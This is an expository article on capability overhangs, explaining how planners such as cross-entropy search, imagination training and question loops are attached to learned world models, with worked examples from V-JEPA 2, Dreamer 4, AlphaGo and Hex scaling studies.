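# Capability overhang: when a strong world model exists before a planner is attached to it

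## What world models, planners and capability overhangs are

In artificial intelligence, a capability overhang is ability that developers could get out of an existing system quickly and with few resources, but have not yet. One form involves an agent's world model, which predicts how a situation will develop, and its planner, which uses such predictions to choose actions. Developers can build and improve a world model without a planner. If world models improve for years while the agents built on them lag, attaching a good planner could make much of the accumulated ability usable at once. People disagree about how likely this is and how large the gain would be, partly because they use the terms loosely.

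### Prediction with and without actions

A world model is a learned model that assigns probabilities to what may come next. Its simplest form is p(next state | past), a distribution over next states given everything so far. A world model on its own is like an experienced driver parked beside a busy junction. She can tell that the van will let the bus out and that the cyclist will swing wide of the pothole, but she doesn't act on this knowledge because she has nowhere to go.

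A model of this form is a passive predictor, meaning that it learns only from observations and has no input for an agent's actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, classifies large video generators as passive predictors when people use them for forecasting. Its examples include OpenAI's Sora and the base models of Nvidia's Cosmos, which continue a video from its opening frames.

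Now the driver wonders what would happen if she pulled out, or if she let the bus go first. A model that estimates p(next state | past, action) for each choice is an action-conditioned world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) counts a model as action-conditioned only if the action under consideration is an input, so including past actions in the history is not enough.

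Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of how machines learn to make decisions, treats an action-conditioned model of images as equivalent to a video generator with an action input added, but the model must treat the action as a cause of what it predicts. In recorded traffic, hard braking often comes just before a collision because drivers brake hard when they are already in trouble. A model that learned only this correlation would predict that braking causes crashes, and a driver who trusted it would avoid braking. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) states formally that the predicted distribution of outcomes must equal the one that would follow if somebody set the action to a given value. The paper assumes conditions under which this holds, but recorded data do not guarantee those conditions.

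Researchers disagree about which of these models count as world models. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a robotics survey, uses the term only for models of how a system evolves under actions, which excludes generators that merely produce plausible video. *World Models* (2026), a broader survey, also requires usefulness in decisions and rollouts, which are chains of predictions in which each predicted state is the input for the next. The wide sense, with or without actions, fits the overhang question better because that question is about predictors that exist before anyone uses them to make decisions. A definition that required such use would exclude them.

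Neither sense requires a model to understand the laws of physics. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 200 works and concluded that current world models sample from patterns in their training data and do not solve the underlying physics. Such a model can predict ordinary traffic well but do poorly on a kind of accident that was rare in its training data.

### Goals, planners and agents

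The robotics paper *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) observes that accurate prediction alone does not determine whether a future state serves the goal. Something also has to score the predicted futures. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, a reward function does this. In the simplest case, it gives a reward of 1 when the system reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. A planner is a procedure that compares the predicted results of possible actions and chooses among the actions according to the goal.

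Suppose the driver is now due at the airport. Waiting for the bus delays her by one minute, which she scores as −1. Pulling out loses no time but carries a 2 percent chance of a collision, which she rates as badly as losing 200 minutes. The expected score for pulling out is 0.02 × −200, or −4, so she waits. If her world model had wrongly put the chance of a collision at 0.2 percent, pulling out would have scored −0.4 and she would have gone. She would have compared the scores correctly but chosen the worse action, with a true expected loss of 3 points relative to waiting. This loss is called regret, and a planner in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* has to minimize it.

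To score a predicted future, a planner also has to determine what happens in it. Wang and colleagues examined 163 papers that implement world models and found only six whose models let another program query object states or physical parameters while the model runs. Without such an interface, a planner has to infer from images or internal representations whether the parcel in the predicted scene has arrived.

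Some decisions are made without comparing possible futures. A commuter crossing a familiar junction, for example, reacts to what she sees. A policy is a rule or network that maps a situation directly to an action in this way. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out, whether it chooses by planning, by a policy or by a mixture of the two. A program that computes one route and stops has planned, but it is not an agent because it does not repeat this cycle. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that an agent must plan or a model must predict.

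A non-agentic system, by contrast, answers questions or makes predictions but has no goals of its own about what happens in the world. The "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues is one example. The term "non-agentic" describes only the system itself, so someone with a goal could still ask it one question after another and use the answers to decide what to do.

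*V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper from Meta on a video model, describes a world model that was trained before a planner was attached to it. The researchers first trained a predictor on more than a million hours of internet video, without action data. They then trained an action-conditioned version with less than 62 hours of robot video. Finally, they gave robot arms in two laboratories a goal image and had a planner search for actions that would lead to it. The arms picked up and placed objects without further training in those laboratories. The first stage used more than 16,000 times as much video as the second. The tasks were modest, so the case is better evidence of how much the two stages can differ in training data than of how much ability the second stage releases.

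The world model and the planner are harder to separate in language models. Murphy points out that the same network is both policy and world model, since it predicts text and also produces the text that serves as an action. "Attaching a planner" may then mean training the model further or adding a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its outputs.

### From hardware overhang to capability overhang

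The word "overhang" came from discussions of computing power. An early use, possibly the first in writing, is in *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post on how abruptly AI might surpass people. Processors ran at two billion cycles a second while neurons fired perhaps a hundred times, but nobody knew how to use the faster hardware for thinking. Yudkowsky argued that getting AI right could therefore produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". The term may be older, since the post mentions "a subtler sort of hardware overhang" as though readers already knew the ordinary sort. The post also extends the idea beyond hardware, to experimental data that people have gathered and use inefficiently.

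Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, turned the idea into an argument about timing, which Sandberg summarized in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and it can't spread until more machines are available. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps getting cheaper until the software arrives, and its makers can then run many copies, or faster ones, almost immediately. A later breakthrough therefore produces a sharper rise in AI capability. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the research group AI Impacts, gives the usual short definition, which is that enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time anyone has the software.

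In a capability overhang, the predictor corresponds to the idle hardware and the planner to the missing software. One difference is that spare hardware lets people run more copies of a working system or run it faster, whereas a spare predictor would change what a single agent can do.

The older term has since taken on different meanings. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post that asks writers to define the phrase or drop it, reports that acquaintances gave differing definitions. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless, and the discussion beneath it explains why. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so the statement means nothing until someone specifies the methods.

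A careless definition of capability overhang would have the same fault. In principle, a complete and correct world model is enough to work out the best possible policy. In practice, Murphy calls that computation "wildly intractable" when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. An ideal planner with unlimited computing power would thus reveal a vast overhang in any good predictor, and the figure would be of no use to anyone. The definition has to limit the planner:

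Overhang(W) = [highest C(W, P) for any planner P within reach] − C(W, now)

W is the predictor, and C(W, P) is the score of an agent made from W and the planner P on a fixed set of tasks. A planner is "within reach" if developers could attach it soon and cheaply, for instance within six months and for one percent of what W cost to train, including any light training needed to attach it. C(W, now) is the score of the best agent currently built on W. If today's agents complete 20 percent of the tasks and the best planner within reach would bring that to 60 percent, the overhang is 40 percentage points.

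The size of the overhang depends on the tasks, the deadline and the budget, and an estimate that omits them is hard to interpret. A stronger W usually improves existing agents too, so the overhang grows only if the best planner within reach would gain more from the improvement than current agents do. The first term is hard to estimate because it covers planners that nobody has built. Each planner that someone tries sets a minimum for it, but the maximum remains unknown even after a series of disappointing attempts.

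### Gap, speed and discontinuity

The overhang is a gap measured at one moment. It is separate from how fast developers close the gap and from whether closing it breaks with the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such breaks by how many years earlier an advance arrived than expected from the previous rate of progress. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now stands at 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

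The same arithmetic, applied to agents with invented scores, shows how far the three notions come apart.

| Gap (points) | Time to close it | Earlier rate (points per year) | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 years | 4 | none |
| 40 | 1 year | 4 | 9 years |
| 40 | 1 year | 40 | none |
| 4 | 1 week | 4 | about 1 year |

A large gap can close without a discontinuity, and a very fast change can continue a trend that was already fast. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, and calls it moderate from ten years and large from a hundred. Those thresholds suit ships and bridges, whose records go back centuries. For AI agents, a threshold of several years is more sensible. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found that 12 contained at least one large discontinuity that clearly departed from the earlier trend. However,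 it had picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so the share among all trends is probably lower. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contained no discontinuity of even ten years.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count a sudden return to the old trend after a long stall as a discontinuity. Suppose agents' scores rise from 0 to 20 points in five years, stay flat for another five and then jump to 40. Measured from the last advance, the jump represents five years of progress at the earlier rate and came after five years, so the discontinuity is zero. An analyst who includes the flat years in the trend gets a rate of two points a year instead of four and, measuring from the last flat reading, finds a discontinuity of nearly ten years. An overhang presupposes that agents have lagged, so any estimate of the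 jump's size needs a stated baseline.

*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on why AI researchers disagree about safety, contrasts a true step with a steep but continuous slope that looks like a step from a distance. Benchmark results that appear once a year cannot distinguish the two. The term "slow takeoff", which many writers use for a smooth rise of AI, adds to the confusion. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth rise may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

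Which of these quantities matters most depends on the worry. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* ties the chance to react mainly to clock time, and connects a break in the trend with the danger that one company or government gains a lead others can't close. *The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 post that applied the word “overhang” to language models, also focused on clock time and regarded even a smooth transition as very dangerous if it took only weeks or months.

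These definitions leave two questions open. Does building the predictor first make the later jump in agent capability larger than if predictors and agents had advanced together? And if a jump is coming, what could observers measure to predict it?

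## How a planner is attached to a predictor, and what it costs

To turn a passive predictor into an agent, developers have to add an input for actions, a goal or score, a procedure that searches for or learns good actions, and a loop that carries out an action and observes again.

The missing action input limits accuracy as well as control. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out, a passive predictor averages over whatever the people in its data did. If half the recorded drivers pulled out and half waited, it gives each future a probability of 50 percent, whatever the driver is about to do. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that more training cannot remove this error. For any predictor g without an action input, the average error over candidate actions is

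error(g) = I(action; outcome | history) + D(average future, g)

The first term, the mutual information, is how much the choice of action would reveal about the outcome. It is zero only where the action makes no difference, and it is one bit if pulling out and waiting are equally likely candidates and always lead to different scenes. The second term is how far g's prediction is from the true average over actions, and it is the only part that training can reduce.

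Developers can add the missing parts by searching at decision time, training a policy inside the world model, or asking the model questions in words.

### Search at decision time

A planner can search through the world model afresh each time the agent has to act. A common procedure is the cross-entropy method, which *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out in full. An encoder turns the current image and an image of the goal into lists of numbers, z₁ and z_goal. The planner then works in rounds:

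1. Draw N action sequences, each H steps long, from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance S. The distribution is wide at first.
2. Roll each sequence out with the world model f, so that z at step t + 1 is f(z_t, a_t).
3. Give each sequence a cost, the squared distance between its predicted end state and the goal: C = ‖z_{H+1} − z_goal‖².
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost and refit the distribution to them: μ = (1/K) Σ a and S = (1/K) Σ (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ, with both sums over the K sequences.
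5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return μ.

Suppose a robot hand has to move 8 cm to the right, and the planner is choosing a single move. It samples moves of −6, −1, 2, 5 and 9 cm. If the world model is accurate, the best two are 5 and 9, so the planner draws its next samples from a distribution with a mean of 7 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. Most of these samples will be near 8 cm, although none of the first five moves was correct.

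The robot then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control. Each new plan starts from an observed state instead of a predicted one, so a small prediction error doesn't necessarily make the task fail.

A planner adds computation to every decision. With N candidate sequences of H steps each, it needs N × H predictions per round. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps the best 10 and runs 15 rounds, so it evaluates 4,500 sequences before the agent makes one move. Simple tasks need far less. For navigation, the same paper assumes that the robot travels in a straight line, so 120 candidates and a single round are enough.

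### Imagination training

Imagination training does most of the planning computation in advance by having a policy learn inside the world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses this method to build Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft.

Each practice run starts from a moment in recorded play. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the two alternate to produce a rollout. A reward model scores the predicted frames. Because the reward may come after the rollout ends, a value model learns to estimate the total still to come. For a rollout in which the game doesn't end, its target at step t is

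R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward and v_t is the value model's estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout instead of that estimate. The discount γ is 0.997, so later rewards count for less. At Minecraft's 20 frames a second, a reward about 12 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one.

Training makes the chosen action more likely when R_t is higher than v_t, meaning the rollout went better than expected, and less likely when R_t is lower. A penalty also holds the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates human players, which keeps its behavior reasonable.

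The finished policy acts immediately, without search, but it is less flexible because it was trained only on particular tasks, whereas a search planner can start working toward a new goal image right away. Developers can also combine the two. *V-JEPA 2* suggests training a policy in imagination and starting the search from its choices.

### A question loop

A predictor that answers questions in words doesn't need a separate action input, because the question can describe the action. A short program can then turn its answers into behavior:

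1. Describe the situation, the goal and a deadline.
2. Ask for several plans. The same predictor can supply them if the program asks what a competent person might do.
3. For each plan, ask how likely the goal is to be met if somebody carries the plan out.
4. Carry out the first step of the plan with the highest probability.
5. Add what happened to the description and start again.

The choice in step 4 follows the rule that Yu gives for planning with any action-conditioned model, which is to pick the action with the highest expected score. When the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rule becomes

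best plan = the plan a that maximizes P(goal met | situation, do(a))

The notation do(a) means that somebody sets the action from outside, whatever people in that situation usually do.

Suppose the driver from the junction asks how to reach the airport by nine. The predictor gives her a 70 percent chance of arriving on time if she drives, 85 if she takes the train and 75 if she takes a taxi, so she walks to the station. There she learns that the train is late. She adds the delay to her description of the situation and asks again. The predictor now gives 40 percent for the train and 65 for the taxi, so she calls a taxi. A scaffold could query the predictor in her place. Bengio and colleagues describe a loop of this kind in their proposal for a Scientist AI.

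The loop requires no training and uses a handful of questions per step. Its weak point is the list of plans. A task with 20 steps and five options at each step has about 95 trillion possible plans, and the loop compares perhaps ten, so it can do no better than the best plan proposed. The cross-entropy method faces the same growth in possibilities, but it can shift its sampling toward plans that score well, which is harder to do when the plans are sentences.

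### What attachment cost for a robot arm

V-JEPA 2's second training stage, on less than 62 hours of robot video, added a new predictor as well as a planner. The researchers froze the encoder, a network of about a billion parameters that turns images into lists of numbers, and trained a 300-million-parameter action-conditioned predictor, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on top of it. The encoder had already learned to summarize a scene from internet video, and the new predictor learned from the robot video how an arm's movements change that summary.

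The robot recordings came from Droid, a public collection in which people operate a robot arm remotely. The researchers used no rewards, task descriptions or success labels, and they kept failed attempts. They computed each action from the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between frames. Such data take little work to produce by the standards of robotics because nobody has to label them, but collecting them still requires a robot and a person to operate it.

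The team then tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid and compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot behavior. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings and then from all of Droid, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC used 23,000 recordings. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
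|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The samples are small. The arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. Chance or the extra goal images in the longer task could explain this. The advantage over Octo is too large on most tasks for such noise to explain.

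In a second comparison, the video generator Cosmos produced a weaker agent than V-JEPA 2 did, despite far more passive training. Its developers had trained it on 20 million hours of video, and the V-JEPA 2 team fine-tuned it on Droid with actions as an input. In the one laboratory where the team compared the two models, Cosmos reached positions in 80 percent of trials but never placed the cup or the box. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80 percent of trials and the box in 50 percent.

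Speed accounts for some of this. Cosmos generates video, and it took four minutes to choose one action from 80 samples in each of ten rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts only summaries. On the same graphics card, it chose an action in 16 seconds with 800 samples per round, so each prediction took about 2 milliseconds instead of 300. A full pick-and-place attempt has 18 steps, which would take about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos. Since Cosmos searched a tenth as many samples, the test can't separate the effect of poor predictions from the effect of too few samples. Both matter when estimating an overhang, because adding a planner to a predictor that is too slow to search gives little new ability until somebody makes the predictor faster.

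People also did part of the planning. For pick-and-place, they gave the robot three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The program switched between the images after fixed numbers of steps. The planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. So 62 hours of action data can be enough for short movements toward a goal that a person has already divided into stages. Other teams have used much more action data, including 6,692 hours for RoboJEPA, another robot world model.

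### What attachment cost in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 on the longer task of finding a diamond in Minecraft, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They trained the agent only on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, so it never interacted with the real game during training.

Training had three phases. The researchers first taught a two-billion-parameter network to predict video, using the players' actions as an input. They then added small output networks for actions and rewards and trained these on recordings of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, while the main network continued to learn video prediction. Finally, they ran imagination training with the main network frozen, so that only the small policy and value networks changed. Training the whole network in this last phase improved the agent slightly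 more but took more computing. Most of the agent's improvement from imagination training therefore came from changing small networks attached to a predictor that was already trained.

#### How many action labels the predictor needed

In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but withheld most of the action records. They then gave the model the player's actions and measured how closely its predictions matched real video, using PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, and SSIM, which compares their structure. On the scale below, 0 percent is the score of a model trained without any actions, and 100 percent is the score of a model trained with all of them.

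| Video with actions | Share of all video | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.4% | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 3.9% | 85% | 100% |

The model could also predict the effects of actions in places where it had seen only unlabeled video. Most of Minecraft happens in the Overworld, and two other regions, the Nether and the End, have different terrain and colors. The researchers trained a model on video of all three but supplied actions only for the Overworld. In the other two, it achieved 76 percent of the PSNR and 80 percent of the SSIM of a model trained with actions for all three. The unlabeled video mattered, because a model that had never seen the Nether predicted it poorly.

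This is good evidence that a predictor can learn most of what it knows without action labels. *OnlyAct* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another video world model, which needed only a modest labeled set after large-scale training without labels. The Minecraft test, however, covered predictions 16 frames long, less than a second of play, and evaluated the predicted images rather than success at tasks. The agent that found diamonds had learned from all the action records, so nobody knows how it would have played with only 100 hours of them.

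#### How well the agent played

Each agent played 1,000 games of 60 minutes, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. The table shows the share of games in which each agent obtained each of three increasingly difficult items.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
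| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

VPT is an earlier agent from OpenAI. OpenAI used the contractor recordings to train a program that guesses actions from video, used that program to label 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, and trained a policy to imitate the labelled actions. Gemma 3 is Google's general model of images and text, trained with much more data and computing power than the Minecraft world model.

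The difference between the last two rows is the effect of imagination training. It raised the rate for iron pickaxes by 12 percentage points and allowed the agent to get diamonds, though only in about seven games out of 1,000. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe, in games where the agent made one, from 17 minutes to 13. Even before imagination training, learning to predict the game had made it easier to learn to play it. An imitator that started from the world model made iron pickaxes in 16.9 percent of games, against 0.6 percent for one that started from scratch.

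A third contribution came from people, who wrote the fixed list of 25 subtasks that Dreamer 4 followed during the games, from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. When the imitator built on the world model was trained without task instructions, it made iron pickaxes in 0.1 percent of games instead of 16.9 percent. At that milestone, breaking the goal into subtasks therefore helped at least as much as imagination training did. VPT had no such instructions either, so its scores of zero make its training method look worse than it was by comparison.

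The predictor could also use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Even so, a person playing inside it with a mouse and keyboard completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model.

### Watching is not intervening

The action labels in both experiments were recorded alongside the video, but labels alone don't make a predictor safe to plan with. In recorded behavior, a hidden cause can influence both what people do and what happens next, which statisticians call confounding.

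Suppose that every recorded driver who pulled out at a certain junction got across safely. Pulling out there might always be safe. Or oncoming drivers might wave people through half the time, with the recorded drivers pulling out only when they saw a wave that the camera missed. Both junctions would produce the same recordings, however many were made, but a planner that decides to pull out would succeed every time at the first and half the time at the second. Yu proves that such pairs of environments exist, with these same success rates.

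Actions missing from the data cause a separate problem. If no recorded driver reversed away from the junction, many different models of reversing fit the data equally well. Recordings can show what an action does only if they contain that action in similar situations and the recorded history includes everything that affected both the choice and the outcome.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that these conditions hold in fully instrumented simulators and in many tabletop robot setups, where the log contains the information available to the controller. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 come close to meeting these conditions. Dreamer 4's input, for example, is the Minecraft screen, which is also what a player mainly acts on.

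Hafner and colleagues had to guard against a related error in Dreamer 4. Contractors who set out to find diamonds found them more often than others did, so a world model given the current task might predict diamonds just because the task was to find them. They designed the network so that the task could influence the policy but not the predicted frames. To avoid optimistic predictions, they also trained video prediction on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra recordings of successful tasks.

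Ordinary video of people is harder to use because it shows what changed but often not which action caused the change, as *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains. One response is to learn latent actions, internal variables that summarize what changed between two frames. Developers can later match these to a robot's real commands with a small labeled set. But latent actions may also include changes that no one controlled, such as those caused by a gust of wind. Yu and colleagues warn that when a model infers the actions, the data generally don't determine the effects of real actions, even if researchers can reset the scene and try again.

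Another shortcut avoids the action input. The system predicts a video of what will happen next, then infers which actions would match it. Yu shows that under ideal conditions this amounts to imitation. If the model learned from recordings of people, it predicts the futures those people would have produced and infers the actions they would have taken. Such a system may learn faster than an ordinary imitator, but it doesn't compare alternatives, so, unlike a planner with a correct action-conditioned model, it has no way to improve on mediocre demonstrators.

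The remedy for missing evidence is to act and record the result. In Yu's simplest case, a single well-chosen trial is enough to identify the better action. More realistic cases need more. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* gives a formula for how many recordings of an action are missing in a given type of scene:

missing = n × [1/(B × M) − p], or zero if this is negative

Here n is the number of recordings, B is the number of possible actions, p is the share of recordings that contain the action, and M is the maximum extra weight that training may give to a rare example. With 10,000 recordings, ten actions and a maximum weight of 20, an action that nobody took would need about 50 new recordings. Extra weight can make up for a rare action but not an absent one, because there are no examples to weight. Training the model on its own rollouts doesn't help either, because they contain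 no new evidence. So filling a gap can take little data, provided that somebody is able and willing to carry out the action.

The question loop is especially prone to confounding. Suppose we ask a predictor whether a company will survive the year if it hires a restructuring adviser. Companies that hire such advisers are usually in trouble, so the predictor may give a low probability even if the adviser would help. A full description of the company's finances would reduce this error, because the hiring would then add less information about the company's condition. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes the same problem in agents built from several language-model components. It shows that a model can predict recorded outcomes accurately but mispredict the effect of an action, and pass the error on to later components.

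### Cheap attachment in open-ended domains

Both experiments support the idea that a planner can be attached to a predictor with few hours of action data. But the cost of collecting an hour of that data varies widely between fields.

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that the main obstacle to better agents in many fields is the time and resources it takes to act and find out how well the action worked. In machine-learning engineering, a single action may be training a model, which can take days. In science, checking a result can take months. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on 23,000 robot recordings that lasted seconds each, but no one could afford to run 23,000 clinical trials. Yang proposes letting agents practice mostly inside a world model and use the real world sparingly, but the world model still needs a source of knowledge about such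 actions.

Goals are also harder to supply. A photograph can specify where a cup should go, and Minecraft's records show when a player obtains a diamond, but no image shows a successful research program or a well-run company. Yang therefore counts a model of rewards and a model of realistic tasks as parts of the world model, and suggests adding a model of how much time and money each action takes. Neither experiment tested whether developers can build these parts cheaply. People chose the goals and divided them into steps in both experiments.

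Using language can avoid some of these requirements. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that text already contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. A predictor trained on text has learned from reports of thousands of clinical trials without anyone running them again, and developers can ask it about a trial that nobody has run. This is a better reason to expect attaching a planner to be easy outside robotics than either the robot arm or the Minecraft experiment provides, but neither experiment tested it, because neither used a question loop. Developers could connect such a loop to an existing predictor in an afternoon. How much ability this would add depends on whether the predictor's answers describe what a plan would cause or only what usually happens to people who choose it.

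## How much ability a planner adds to a fixed model

Suppose a model proposes plans for a task, and each plan has a 2 percent chance of working. An agent that carries out the first proposal succeeds 2 percent of the time. Now add a perfect predictor, which can tell in advance whether a plan will work, and let a planner pick the best of N proposals. The agent fails only if all N plans are bad:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^N

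With the same model proposing the plans, ten proposals give an 18 percent success rate and 100 give 87 percent. Each proposal adds less than the one before, from 2 percentage points for the first to about 0.3 for the hundredth.

The formula assumes that the proposals succeed or fail independently. If a model always solves the same 2 percent of tasks and never solves the others, choosing among 100 of its plans leaves its success rate at 2 percent. Real models lie between these cases, so researchers have to measure what selection adds. The cleanest measurements come from board games, where they can run the same network with and without search.

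### Go with and without search

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. As Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe it, the program had a policy network that predicted the moves of human experts, with 57 percent accuracy, and a value network that estimated who would win from a given position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combined them:

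1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N counts earlier visits.
2. On reaching a new position, estimate the winner by averaging the value network's output with the result of one quick simulated game.
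3. Update Q and N for every move along the path.
4. Repeat until time runs out, then play the most visited move.

The bonus directs the search toward moves an expert might play. It shrinks with each visit, so after enough simulations their results matter more than the network's first guess.

Elo ratings, a scale from chess, express playing strength. Only differences between ratings have a meaning:

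P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The table gives ratings for versions of AlphaGo that ran on one machine with five seconds per move. A player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four, and a player with a 400-point lead should win ten in eleven.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with policy and value networks | 2,177 |
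| Search with policy network and quick games | 2,416 |
| Full program | 2,890 |

On the same scale, the best commercial program was rated 1,929, and Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion, was rated 2,908. Adding search therefore raised the policy network from below the best commercial program to about Fan Hui's level.

The version with quick games but no value network is the closest to an overhang, because its move predictors learned only from records of human play, without search. Adding search and the rules of Go raised the rating by 899 points.

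AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports an Elo rating of 3,055 for its raw network, which plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, and 5,185 for the program with search. The difference of 2,130 points implies odds of more than 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search. Nobody could check such odds by direct play, and the estimate is based on a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength.

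Search had also shaped AlphaGo Zero's network. In practice games, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, and the developers trained the network to reproduce the move probabilities from the search. This training could have narrowed or widened the gap. The raw network had already absorbed results from millions of searches, which made it stronger on its own and left less for search to add. But training had also fitted the network to the search that would use it, so the same search might add less to a predictor built for another purpose. AlphaGo Zero had hardly any overhang as defined here, because its planner was there from the start, and the 2,130 points instead measure how much a strong agent can depend on its planner.

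The rules of Go are also an exact world model, because they determine the position after any move. Yang observes that superhuman agents have appeared where simulators were perfect or actions took few resources. Within board games, however, a learned model can replace the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which searches over a model it has learned and plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a language model on game data to track the board, list the legal moves and score them. With tree search over its predictions, the model reached grandmaster level in chess while evaluating only about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

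### Search as a substitute for training

An Elo gain is hard to translate into other fields. The amount of extra training that would have produced the same improvement translates more easily. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, estimated this amount for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, which resembles AlphaGo Zero's, then held each network fixed and varied the search tree from 1 to 512 positions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses some of these results, notes that the search during training stayed at 64 positions, so the differences come entirely from search during play.

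On a 9 × 9 board, a tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a 15-fold increase in search computation at the same playing strength. By this rule, a 225-fold increase in search would improve play about as much as a 100-fold increase in training. If training computation had been growing tenfold every two years, the added search would equal four years of progress, enough to count as a discontinuity if it arrived all at once.

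Jones suggests that search can compete with training, even though it adds computation to every move, because it has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. But the rule holds only over a limited range. For any one network, strength follows an S-shaped curve as search increases, so more search eventually adds little.

A planner can also improve an agent during training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated this effect from the effect of search at decision time. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, a box-pushing puzzle, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

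| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Search during training accounts for about 44 points of the 53-point difference between the first and last rows. Search after training adds about 10 points, and only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly.

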